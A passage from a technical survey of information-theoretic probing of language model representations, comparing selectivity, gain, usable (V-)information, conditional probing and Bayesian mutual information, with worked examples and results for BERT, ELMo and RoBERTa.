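| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.74 | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.99 | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.51 | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 | 0.05 (1.2%) |
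| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.22 | 0.30 (8.0%) |

In part-of-speech tagging, BERT's gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages. In predicting relations, it was positive in all eleven, but it was less than 5% of the label entropy in five of them, and the largest gain was 12.2%, for English. The English gain looks larger on other measures, since BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that the fastText probe had left and raised accuracy from 78% to 91%.

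The count of five languages is rough. In Czech the gain was only 0.02 bits. The Marathi test set has 412 tokens, so the difference between 83% and 79% accuracy there is about 16 tokens.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, so tagging is a poor task for finding out what contextual vectors add. They also estimated this ambiguity by counting how often each word had each tag in the treebanks. Knowing the word left 0.26 bits of uncertainty about its tag in English, 0.08 in Turkish and 0.06 in Finnish. They warn that these estimates are too low, because a word that occurs only once always appears to have a single tag. Still, if the true value for Finnish is close to 0.06 bits, even a perfect contextual vector could hardly have improved on the word alone.

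Comparisons with a type-level baseline remain useful for current models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used text to predict how strongly audiobook narrators had emphasized each word, on a three-level scale. Guessing each word's most frequent level was right 62.0% of the time. A linear probe scored 62.9% on the input embeddings of Qwen3.8 27B, which ignore context, and 66.7% on its contextual vectors. The difference of about four points measures what context adds, as the gain does, but in accuracy rather than bits.

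Those four points do not have to come from the language model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained a classifier that takes the whole sentence as input, with one random vector per word type, and it reached 66.6%. It learned from the labels how to use the neighbouring words as context.

### Negative estimates

The true gain is never negative, but six of the eleven estimates for tagging are. Since $\hat{\mathcal{G}} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_2 - \mathrm{KL}_1$, the estimate is negative whenever the BERT probe's error exceeds the control probe's error by more than the true gain.

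In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.36. If the word can be recovered from BERT's vector, the vector cannot truly leave more uncertainty than the word does, so $H(T\mid R)$ is at most 0.23 bits. Ignoring sampling error in the test set, at least 0.13 of the BERT probe's 0.36 bits is then the probe's own error.

A better probe for BERT must also exist in principle. It would recover the word from BERT's vector, look up the word's fastText vector and pass that to the fastText probe, giving a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. None of the 50 MLPs came close to this figure. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning $\mathrm{id}$ and the look-up function from a limited training set. The control probe did not have to learn either function, because the researchers gave it the fastText vectors. FastText also builds its vectors partly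 from the letter sequences within a word, so a probe can use a familiar ending to tag a word that was not in its training set.

This has an odd consequence for the rule that the best probe is always the right one. The best lower bound on BERT's information about Turkish tags, 2.80 bits, comes from the fastText probe. The probe trained on BERT itself gives a bound of only 2.67 bits.

Positive estimates can be just as wrong. As long as every word type has its own vector, fastText, one-hot and random vectors all identify the word, so they carry the same information about its tag, and the true gain is the same for all three controls. The estimated gains for English were 0.16, 0.41 and 0.48 bits, respectively, and the differences can only come from errors in the control probes. For a word that was not in the training data, a probe on one-hot or random vectors can do no better than guess.

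Some of these estimates are higher than the true gain can be. The gain cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains once the word is known, and that uncertainty cannot exceed the cross-entropy of the fastText probe. In Tamil, this limits the gain to 0.47 bits, but the estimated gain over one-hot vectors was 0.99 bits. The one-hot estimates for tagging exceed the limit in eight of the eleven languages, though by only 0.02 bits in English. It would be a mistake to read these one-hot estimates as the number of bits that BERT adds from context.

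Two of the framework's creators later revised it to take account of limited data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much a representation improves the predictions of a learner that has seen a particular set of examples. Information in this sense can be negative. Suppose that two fair coins are independent, but a learner with no data starts out believing that they match two times in three. Without seeing the first coin, the learner gives each side of the second a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy of 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, the cross-entropy is

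$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 1.085 \text{ bits}.$$

The first coin has given the learner −0.085 bits of information about the second, even though the mutual information between the coins is zero.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on datasets ranging from one example to a whole treebank. In English tagging, the results for random vectors slowly approached those for fastText as the data increased, which is expected if the two carry the same information. When probes learned to label English relations from very few examples, the information was negative for BERT and similar networks but positive for fastText. The networks' long vectors made it easy for the probe to overfit, so it predicted worse than a learner that ignored the vectors. A negative value here correctly measures what the probe could do with that much data, whereas in the original framework it could only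 be an error.

More data reduces the problem, but the two probes still have unequal starting points. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains that comparing a layer with the word embeddings through separate probes lowers the layer's score for any information about the word's identity that it has discarded, even if it has added information from the context. BERT's vectors for Turkish might contain useful clues from the sentence and still score below fastText because the word itself is harder to read from them. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this problem in their ELMo experiment by also giving the probe the word's initial vector.

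## Whether selectivity and gain measure the same thing

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks change the labels and keep the representation, while Pimentel and colleagues' control functions do the reverse. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two procedures are equivalent because the errors of the two scores differ only by irrelevant terms, and that both scores select much the same probes. Belinkov accepts this in a survey, calling the two criteria "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically". Equivalence would make the choice between them a matter of convenience. But Zhu and Rudzicz's proof requires control labels and a control function unlike those originally proposed, and the two scores agreed only weakly in their experiment.

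### The derivation

Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity in accuracy, so Zhu and Rudzicz first restate it in bits. Let $T$ be the real tag and $K$ the control label. A selective probe has a low cross-entropy on the real task and a high one on the control task, so the real task's cross-entropy is now the one to subtract:

$$S = H_{q_K}(K\mid R) - H_{q_T}(T\mid R).$$

The two probes have the same design, and each trains on one set of labels. Zhu and Rudzicz's equation for a probe's cross-entropy applies to both, with $\mathrm{KL}_T$ and $\mathrm{KL}_K$ for their divergences from the true probabilities:

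$$H_{q_T}(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_T,$$

$$H_{q_K}(K\mid R) = H(K) - I(K;R) + \mathrm{KL}_K.$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

$$S = I(T;R) - I(K;R) + H(K) - H(T) + \mathrm{KL}_K - \mathrm{KL}_T.$$

Zhu and Rudzicz then assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, which makes $I(K;R)$ zero. The two entropies do not depend on the probe. Selectivity is then $I(T;R)$ minus an error of

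$$\Delta_S = \mathrm{KL}_T - \mathrm{KL}_K + H(T) - H(K).$$

With $\mathrm{KL}_C$ for the control probe's divergence, the earlier formula for the estimated gain gives an error of

$$\Delta_G = \mathrm{KL}_T - \mathrm{KL}_C.$$

Both errors are therefore differences between two KL divergences, with an added constant in the case of selectivity. Assuming that the probe on the real task is equally good in both procedures, $\mathrm{KL}_T$ cancels in the comparison:

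$$\Delta_S - \Delta_G = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_K + H(T) - H(K).$$

The appendix to Zhu and Rudzicz's published paper gives the two divergences the opposite signs to those that follow from their equations. They also omit the logarithm from several formulas. Neither error matters much, because their conclusion requires only that $\mathrm{KL}_C$ and $\mathrm{KL}_K$ be irrelevant to the comparison.

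Zhu and Rudzicz argue that these terms are irrelevant by assuming that a probe trained on meaningless labels or meaningless vectors gives the same probabilities for every input. But a real probe trained on limited data will find some accidental patterns, and a large probe will usually find more than a small one. So $\mathrm{KL}_K$ can differ between probes even when the labels are independent of the vectors, which matters if the score is used to choose a probe.

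In this derivation, selectivity approximates $I(T;R)$, while gain approximates $I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$. Even if their errors were equal, the two scores would be the same only if the control function removed all information about the tag.

### Random labels that the vectors reveal

Hewitt and Liang drew their control labels at random, but every token of a word type has the same label. If the vector identifies the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, no uncertainty about the control label remains:

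$$H(K\mid R) = 0, \qquad I(K;R) = H(K).$$

The mutual information that the proof sets to zero is in fact as large as it can be.

Published results confirm that the labels and vectors are strongly related. If they were independent, no probe could reliably do better on new text than always guessing the most common label. On the trained GPT-2, all three of Li and colleagues' methods beat that baseline by more than 40 percentage points.

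Voita and Titov found the same dependence when they used ELMo's vectors to compress the control labels. A code that treats all 45 labels as equally likely needs about 5.5 bits per token. With the vectors, the code was 7 to 19 times shorter, depending on the layer and the method. Uneven label frequencies cannot explain this. Even if the most common label covered a quarter of all tokens, the entropy would be at least 2 bits, so a code based on frequencies alone would be at most about 2.7 times shorter.

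Assigning a random label to each word type removes the grammar from the task, but it does not make the labels independent of the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by contrast, describes random labels as a way to break any genuine relationship between the activations and the target property.

With $I(K;R) = H(K)$, the entropy of the control labels cancels out of the expansion, leaving

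$$S = \mathrm{KL}_K - \mathrm{KL}_T - H(T\mid R).$$

The last term is the same for every probe on a given representation, so ranking probes by selectivity in bits is the same as ranking them by $\mathrm{KL}_K - \mathrm{KL}_T$, or how much worse they fit the arbitrary labels than the real ones. Zhu and Rudzicz treat this difference as an error that should be small, but for Hewitt and Liang's purposes it is the quantity of interest. They prefer the linear probe to the MLP on ELMo because the linear probe is much worse at learning arbitrary labels.

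A perfect probe, which makes both divergences zero, therefore has a selectivity of $-H(T\mid R)$. This is at most zero, even if the representation fully determines the tag, so selectivity in this form cannot estimate mutual information.

### Control functions that leave no information

The second assumption, in the appendix, is that the control function's output carries no information about the tag. A function that replaces every vector with zeros meets this assumption, but the type-level functions that Pimentel and colleagues used do not, because their output identifies the word. Given the output of their fastText control, only 0.39 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about English tags remained.

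Zhu and Rudzicz describe the control function as a random processor. But a random vector that stays the same for each word type still identifies the word, just as a probe can still learn which random label belongs to each word. If the control function left no information, the gain would be the full mutual information and would no longer compare the contextual vector with the word alone.

The earlier toy text, half "music" and half the ambiguous "love", shows how much the choice of control matters. Its tag entropy is 0.811 bits, and the contextual vector leaves an average uncertainty of 0.234 bits. The table gives the scores for perfect probes, in bits.

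| Control | Kind of score | Uncertainty in the control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags shuffled among all tokens | Selectivity | 0.811 | 0.577 |
| Every vector replaced with zeros | Gain | 0.811 | 0.577 |
| One fixed random label per word | Selectivity | 0 | −0.234 |
| Vector reduced to the word | Gain | 0.500 | 0.266 |
| Tags shuffled among tokens of the same word | Selectivity | 0.500 | 0.266 |

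Zhu and Rudzicz's result holds for the first two rows, where both scores equal the mutual information between the vector and the tag. The third and fourth rows show the controls that the two sides actually proposed, and their scores differ by 0.5 bits, the uncertainty about the tag that remains when only the word is known.

A control like the one in the first row adds little in practice. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that solve formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. For the control, it shuffled whole sequences of labels among the inputs. Control accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its baseline on two tasks and within 0.3 points on the third. Selectivity was therefore almost exactly the real accuracy minus a constant. Such a control can reveal a leak between the training and test data, but it does not measure how much a probe can memorize.

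### A control task that matches gain

The last row of the table is a control task that does measure the same thing as type-level gain. It shuffles the real tags among the occurrences of each word, so that "love" is still a noun half the time and a verb half the time, but no longer in the right sentences. "Music" is always a noun, as before. Once the word is known, the vector has nothing more to reveal about the shuffled tag, so $H(K\mid R) = H(T\mid W)$, where $W$ is the word. With perfect probes,

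$$S = H(T\mid W) - H(T\mid R) = I(T;R\mid W),$$

which is the gain. This design also keeps the ambiguity that Pimentel and colleagues wanted a control task to have.

The two estimates can still differ when the probes are imperfect. The control probe in this task has to recognize the word from the contextual vector, as the real probe does. The control probe for gain receives the word's vector directly, and this advantage helped to produce the negative gains in Turkish and other languages. Shuffling within words should reduce the imbalance, although which tags a word can take may be easier for a probe to learn than how the tag depends on context.

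*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both kinds of control, but bases them on positions instead of words. Its probes predict whether patching a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position.

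One control gives all the vectors at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for word types. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which tests whether a probe can tell successes from failures at the same position. The paper measures selectivity in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Against the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers of main interest, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Like gain, these scores measure what the vector adds to the position, though in AUROC rather than bits.

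### Opposite rankings of ELMo's layers

Selectivity and gain can also rank the layers of a network differently. With the type-level control, the control probe for gain gets the same word vectors for every layer. Its cross-entropy therefore doesn't change, and gain ranks the layers exactly as ordinary cross-entropy does. The control probe for selectivity takes the layer itself as input, so a layer can score higher on selectivity because it makes words harder to recognize.

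Hewitt and colleagues point out that estimating the gain is the same procedure as the older practice of training one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, then subtracting the baseline's score. They applied this procedure to ELMo with linear probes, using its initial word vectors as the baseline. For detailed English tags, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. By contrast, Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were more selective on the second layer than on the first.

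The two experiments used different texts, and one measured bits while the other measured accuracy. The units probably don't explain the reversal, because Voita and Titov measured both of Hewitt and Liang's tasks in bits, including the bits needed to describe the probe, and the control labels took 385 kilobits more than the real tags on the first layer and 509 kilobits more on the second.

### Whether a low divergence means that the probe learned the task

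Zhu and Rudzicz also defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. They identify the first with high mutual information and the second with a low KL divergence, and say that either can cause a low cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy is the sum of $H(T\mid R)$ and the divergence, and neither can be negative, so a low total requires both to be low. They are therefore not alternative causes. Pimentel and colleagues had called the choice between them a false dichotomy, assuming, as they state in a footnote, that Hewitt and Liang's "or" excluded both being true. Zhu and Rudzicz defend a reading of "or" that allows both, so the two papers disagree partly because they interpret the word differently.

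There is a more serious problem with treating a low divergence as a sign that the probe learned the task. The divergence measures how close the probe comes to the best possible predictions from a given vector, not how much it had to learn to make them. Suppose that "love" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time, that the sentence always settles which, and that a perfect probe reads one of three representations:

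| Representation of "love" | $I(T;R)$ | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | What the probe must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random number | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | How common each tag is |
| The tag, written as 0 or 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | Which number stands for which tag |
| The letters of the sentence | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | How to tag the word from its context |

The divergence is zero in all three cases. With the random number, the probe has learned almost nothing about tagging, while with the letters it has learned the whole task. The second and third rows have the same value for every quantity in the equation, even though Hewitt and Liang wanted to tell these two cases apart.

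Their distinction is still meaningful, but the decomposition does not capture it. The second row differs from the third in how large a probe must be and how many labelled examples are needed to train it. Pimentel and Cotterell write in their revision of the framework that there would be no point in using a pretrained network at all with unlimited data and computation.

### Correlations over 10,000 settings

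Zhu and Rudzicz tested the equivalence in practice by training MLP probes on multilingual BERT to predict parts of speech in English, French and Spanish. They tried more than 10,000 settings of learning rate, training length, weight decay and probe size, and averaged each result over four random seeds. For each setting, they trained one probe on the real task, one on random labels and one on random vectors. They drew the random labels and vectors once, before all the experiments.

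They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings have no overall tendency to agree. The first column of results compares selectivity in accuracy with gain in bits. Each of the other two columns compares the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single score.

| Language | Selectivity and gain | Selectivity, in accuracy and in bits | Gain, in accuracy and in bits |
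|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the criteria "highly agree", because the correlations in the first column are similar to those in the other two, which they regard as strong baselines. But all nine correlations are very low. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.16 means that selectivity and gain agree on which of two randomly chosen settings is better about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For French, the figure is about 53%.

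The comparisons between accuracy and bits are weak baselines, because changing the units alone reordered the settings almost completely. One possible reason is that a probe that memorizes many control labels may also make confident mistakes on unseen words. Memorization raises its control accuracy, which lowers selectivity in accuracy, but the confident mistakes can also raise its control cross-entropy, which raises selectivity in bits.

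The derivation concerns selectivity and gain when both are measured in bits. Zhu and Rudzicz recorded both scores but did not report their correlation. That correlation would have been a more direct test, although a high value would have been hard to interpret because both scores subtract the same cross-entropy on the real task.

Using gain to rank settings also differs from what Pimentel and colleagues proposed. They searched separately for the best probe on BERT and the best control probe, and used gain to describe the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz gave both probes the same settings. The true gain is the same for every setting, so the ranking depends only on $\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T$, and a setting can rank higher because it works badly on the random vectors.

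The two scores still led to some of the same practical advice. Stopping before 24,000 training steps could make probes worse on either score, while training for much longer helped little. A small amount of weight decay was useful. Small probes were generally better, though without weight decay a probe with one hidden layer of 40 units did better than simpler ones on both scores. The advice on training length and weight decay comes from plots that show only the best learning rate for each setting, while the correlations cover the whole sweep. This may partly explain why the two scores look more alike in those plots than the correlations suggest.

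Selectivity and gain also share a practical weakness because each depends on the errors of two trained probes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, describe the two scores only as related, and note that both involve intractable terms that researchers have to ignore in practice. They also prove that the guaranteed margin of error is twice as wide for a control-task score as for a single probe. In the standard bound they use, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so a difference between two probes needs four times as much data as a single probe for the same guarantee. The same reasoning applies to gain.

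## Measuring only the information a probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues chose mutual information as the target of probing because its value does not depend on any probe. They proved that this value is the same for every network that gives each sentence its own vectors, because such vectors hold exactly as much information about any property as the sentence itself. Later proposals still measure information in bits, but count only the information that a specified kind of probe can extract.

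### Why every lossless network scores the same

Let $X$ be a sentence and $f$ the network, so that $f(X)$ is the sequence of vectors for its words. By the data-processing inequality, applying a function to the sentence cannot add information about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;X) \ge I(T;f(X)).$$

If $f$ is one-to-one, an inverse function $f^{-1}$ turns the vectors back into the sentence. The inequality applies to this function too:

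$$I(T;f(X)) \ge I(T;f^{-1}(f(X))) = I(T;X).$$

Each side is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. The proof assumes only that the network is one-to-one, so it applies equally to BERT, to a copy of BERT with random weights and to a list of the sentence's letters.

The theorem also changes the meaning of gain, the information that a contextual vector adds to the word. Pimentel and colleagues assume that every token in every sentence has its own vector, so a single vector $R$ identifies the whole sentence and the token's place in it. With $W$ for the word, the true gain is then

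$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;X) - I(T;W) = I(T;X\mid W).$$

The remaining quantity no longer depends on the representation. It is the number of bits that the rest of the sentence adds to the word, which is a property of a language such as English or Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that researchers would learn about language from perfect probes, but nothing about the representations.

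With imperfect probes, estimated gains do differ between networks. But if networks $A$ and $B$ are both lossless and share a control probe, the difference between their estimates is

$$\hat{\mathcal{G}}_A - \hat{\mathcal{G}}_B = \mathrm{KL}_B - \mathrm{KL}_A,$$

where each KL term is the error of the probe on that network. If another network scored 0.20 bits on the English tags where BERT scored 0.16, it would not contain more information. Its probe would have come 0.04 bits closer to the true probabilities.

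The single-vector version of the theorem does not hold for left-to-right language models, because a word's vector contains nothing about the words after it. The theorem still holds for the last token's vector and for all the vectors taken together.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an inverse exists for these models and built one. Their algorithm, SIPIT, takes the vectors from one layer and recovers the text one token at a time. It runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the vectors of a small GPT-2, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

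The proof treats a model's weights as real numbers, but computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions this limitation, though Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even in models with weights rounded to four bits. The 2026 paper also sketches an extension of the proof to a model's output probabilities. If the extension is correct, those probabilities also have the same mutual information with any property as the input text.

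Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is true of mutual information, but SIPIT needs a copy of the model and has to run it many times, while a linear probe can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which also studies GPT-2, similarly says that the vectors determine a single correct answer, which is difficult to compute efficiently.

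### The wrong target

Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate, whereas Pimentel and colleagues doubt whether probing makes sense. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, where mutual information does not account for the work of breaking the code.

They also imagine a representation that gives each sentence its own whole number. Because no two sentences share a number, these numbers have the same mutual information with every grammatical property as BERT's vectors do. A probe trained on them could memorize the tags of the sentences in its training data, but it would have no basis for tagging a new sentence. BERT's vectors make the grammatical information easier for a probe to use, and mutual information doesn't measure that difference.

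Pimentel and colleagues had already suggested that BERT changes how easily a probe can extract the information, but they knew of no good definition of ease of extraction, apart from one "possible exception" in a footnote. They argued that counting the probe's layers would not work, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough. The possible exception was a theory from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had developed for machine learning in general.

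### Usable information

Xu and colleagues start by fixing a set of allowed predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, which they call a predictive family. In probing, this could be all linear probes for 45 tags. The uncertainty that remains about the tag is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(t\mid r)}\right].$$

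The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that members of the family reach or come arbitrarily close to. Usable information, also called V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty when the probe receives the representation:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R).$$

Usable information equals mutual information if the family contains every possible function, and is usually lower if the family is smaller. In the earlier example of "love", a cautious probe extracted 0.478 of the 0.531 available bits. Pimentel and colleagues would treat the missing 0.053 bits as an error in estimating mutual information. But if no member of the family can do better than this probe, the usable information is 0.478 bits, and the probe has extracted all of it.

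A small example shows how processing can create usable information. Suppose a word's vector contains two independent numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The word is a noun if the numbers are equal and a verb if they differ. The vector determines the tag, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

A linear probe can't extract any of this information. Raising the first number from 0 to 1 should make "verb" more likely if the second number is 0, and less likely if the second is 1. A weighted sum has to move in the same direction in both cases, so the best linear probe gives each tag a probability of one half. Suppose a later layer adds a third number, which is 1 when the first two are equal. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but a linear probe can use the new number, so the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit. For a family of MLPs, the usable information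 is 1 bit at both layers.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a standard method of encryption. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the subject of the message, but it raises the usable information from nearly zero. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not break the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable. Unlike mutual information, usable information can differ between the two directions, because many functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The arrow in $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T)$ marks the direction.

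Xu and colleagues require every predictive family to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If a probe in the family gives certain probabilities for one input, the family must also contain a probe that gives those same probabilities for every input. A linear probe can do this by setting its weights to zero, which leaves only the added constants. The condition guarantees that usable information is never negative, because a probe that cannot benefit from the representation can ignore it.

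Researchers can estimate the quantity with ordinary probes. They train a probe from the family to minimize cross-entropy, then average its loss over held-out examples. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that the estimate takes only two models, one trained with the input and one without it.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples, but it is weak at the scale of most probing results. If the probes never give the correct tag a probability below 1/128, one of the bound's two terms is about 0.34 bits for 10,000 examples at 90% confidence. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the bound alone would not support a claim about hundredths of a bit.

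### Giving both probes the word

Measuring usable information avoids the problem of identical scores, but comparing a layer with a baseline raises another. The estimate of gain uses two separate probes and relies on the word being recoverable from the contextual vector. A linear probe may be unable to recover the word, in which case it may do much better when it also receives the word's own vector.

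Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline vector joined end to end with the representation, and another on the baseline vector alone, with zeros filling the remaining positions. The score is the second probe's cross-entropy minus the first's:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to T\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B,R),$$

where $B$ is the baseline. Because both probes have the baseline, the representation gets no credit for repeating it and loses nothing for leaving it out.

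The difference is largest for a representation that contains only what the word leaves open. Suppose that a text consists of four equally common words:

| Word | Tag | What the representation contains |
|---|---|---|
| love | noun or verb, equally often | the tag |
| music | noun | a blank |
| they | pronoun | a blank |
| is | verb | a blank |

For a probe given only the word, the tag is uncertain only when the word is "love", so the average uncertainty is $\tfrac14 \times 1 = 0.25$ bits. For a probe given only the representation, the tag of every "love" is certain. The representation is blank for the other three quarters of the text, where noun, pronoun and verb are equally likely, so the average uncertainty is $\tfrac34\log_2 3 \approx 1.189$ bits. For a probe given both, the tag is always certain.

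Comparing separate probes gives $0.25 - 1.189 = -0.939$ bits, as if the representation were much worse than useless. Conditional probing gives $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$ bits, which is all the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. The first score is negative because the word cannot be worked out from the blank. Poor training explained the negative value in Turkish, but it cannot explain this one because these are the scores of perfect probes.

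Subtracting one score from the other shows what separates them:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T\mid B,R).$$

The difference between the two scores is the usable information that the baseline adds once the probe has the representation. It cannot be negative, so for ideal probes the conditional score is always at least as high as the other.

Xu and colleagues' theory covered only one input, so Hewitt and colleagues extended it to several. In the extended theory, a probe must be able to ignore each input separately. An MLP whose first layer has fixed random weights would not qualify, because that layer mixes the inputs before any trained weight can separate them.

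Conditional probing can also credit a representation for information that is useful only when combined with the baseline. In the example with two numbers, suppose the baseline contains the first number and the layer contains the second. An MLP given both predicts every tag correctly, so the layer has a conditional score of 1 bit, even though the layer alone contains no information about the tag.

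### Results for ELMo and RoBERTa

The table gives Hewitt and colleagues' results, in bits, for five properties in ELMo. They used linear probes, with ELMo's initial word vectors as the baseline. For sentiment, the probe received the average of the vectors in a sentence.

| Property | Separate probes: layer 1 | Separate probes: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
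| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation to the head | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With the 17 broad tags, conditioning halves the first layer's lead because the second layer had lost more of the readable information about the word. With the detailed tags, the remaining lead is only 0.01 bits, too small to interpret. The first layer's sentiment score fell from 0.18 to 0.17. This could not happen with ideal probes and exact averages, so the results contain errors of about this size.

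The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT whose standard version has 12 layers above the word vectors. The next table shows results for the 17 broad tags. Its first two columns of figures are cross-entropies, where lower is better. The last two are scores calculated from them, using baseline cross-entropies of 0.336 bits for the separate probes and 0.335 bits for the conditional ones.

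| RoBERTa layer | Layer alone | Layer with word vector | Score from separate probes | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

When measured with separate probes, information about parts of speech peaks at the fourth layer and falls by a fifth by the last. The conditional score falls by only 3% over the same layers and is highest at the eighth. Most of the apparent loss is of information that the word vectors already supplied. A probe can still use the information RoBERTa adds from context almost to the last layer.

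Other properties behaved differently. Between the fourth and last layers, the score for grammatical relations fell by 0.119 bits with separate probes and by 0.089 bits with conditional ones, so the word vectors explain only about a quarter of the decline. For sentiment, the conditional score fell from 0.188 bits at the seventh layer to 0.076 at the last. The fall was nearly as steep as with separate probes, so sentiment does become harder for a linear probe to extract in RoBERTa's last layers.

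An untrained network's vectors also contain some information about the neighbouring words, so a positive conditional score does not show that training added the information being probed for. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher could use vectors from an untrained copy of the network as the baseline, since the method does not require the baseline to be a word vector.

### A learner that has seen only some of the data

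Usable information depends on the best probe in the family, regardless of how many examples it would take to find that probe. Hewitt and colleagues say they are not concerned with how efficiently a probe learns. But the Marathi probe in the study of eleven languages had only 2,997 training tokens, and defining the family more carefully would not change what the probe could learn from them.

Pimentel and Cotterell include the data in the definition. Their Bayesian mutual information describes a learner that begins with a prior, which states how plausible each possible setting of the probe is before any data arrive. The learner updates the prior with a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples, then predicts by averaging over the settings according to their new plausibility. The score is

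$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N) = H_\theta(T\mid d_N) - H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N).$$

Each term is a cross-entropy. The probabilities are the learner's, but the outcomes occur with their true frequencies.

This is why the score was −0.085 bits in the earlier example of two independent fair coins, where the learner assigned a probability of two-thirds to a match. That probability comes from the prior. The learner in Pimentel and Cotterell starts with one imaginary observation of each side of the second coin, then adds another of whichever side the first coin landed on.

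Two other measures miss the harm. The mutual information is zero, because the coins are independent. If the learner calculated its remaining uncertainty from its own beliefs, it would get

$$\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac13\log_2 3 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 1 bit before it saw the first coin, and would credit that coin with 0.082 bits of information. The learner feels better informed and predicts worse.

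More data corrects this. Suppose the learner's bias counts as two earlier matches and one mismatch, and the learner then observes 100 pairs, of which 50 match. It now assigns a probability of 52/103 to a match, and the score is about −0.00007 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell prove two results about what the score approaches as the learner's data increase. If the true probabilities are among those the learner considers possible, the score approaches the mutual information, under standard technical conditions. Otherwise, it approaches the usable information for the learner's family of probes. Both earlier measures are therefore limits of this score.

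Processing can also help such a learner. In their example, a label depends on how far a count lies above or below its long-run average. A learner that does not know the average predicts better if someone subtracts it from each count first. The subtraction is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged.

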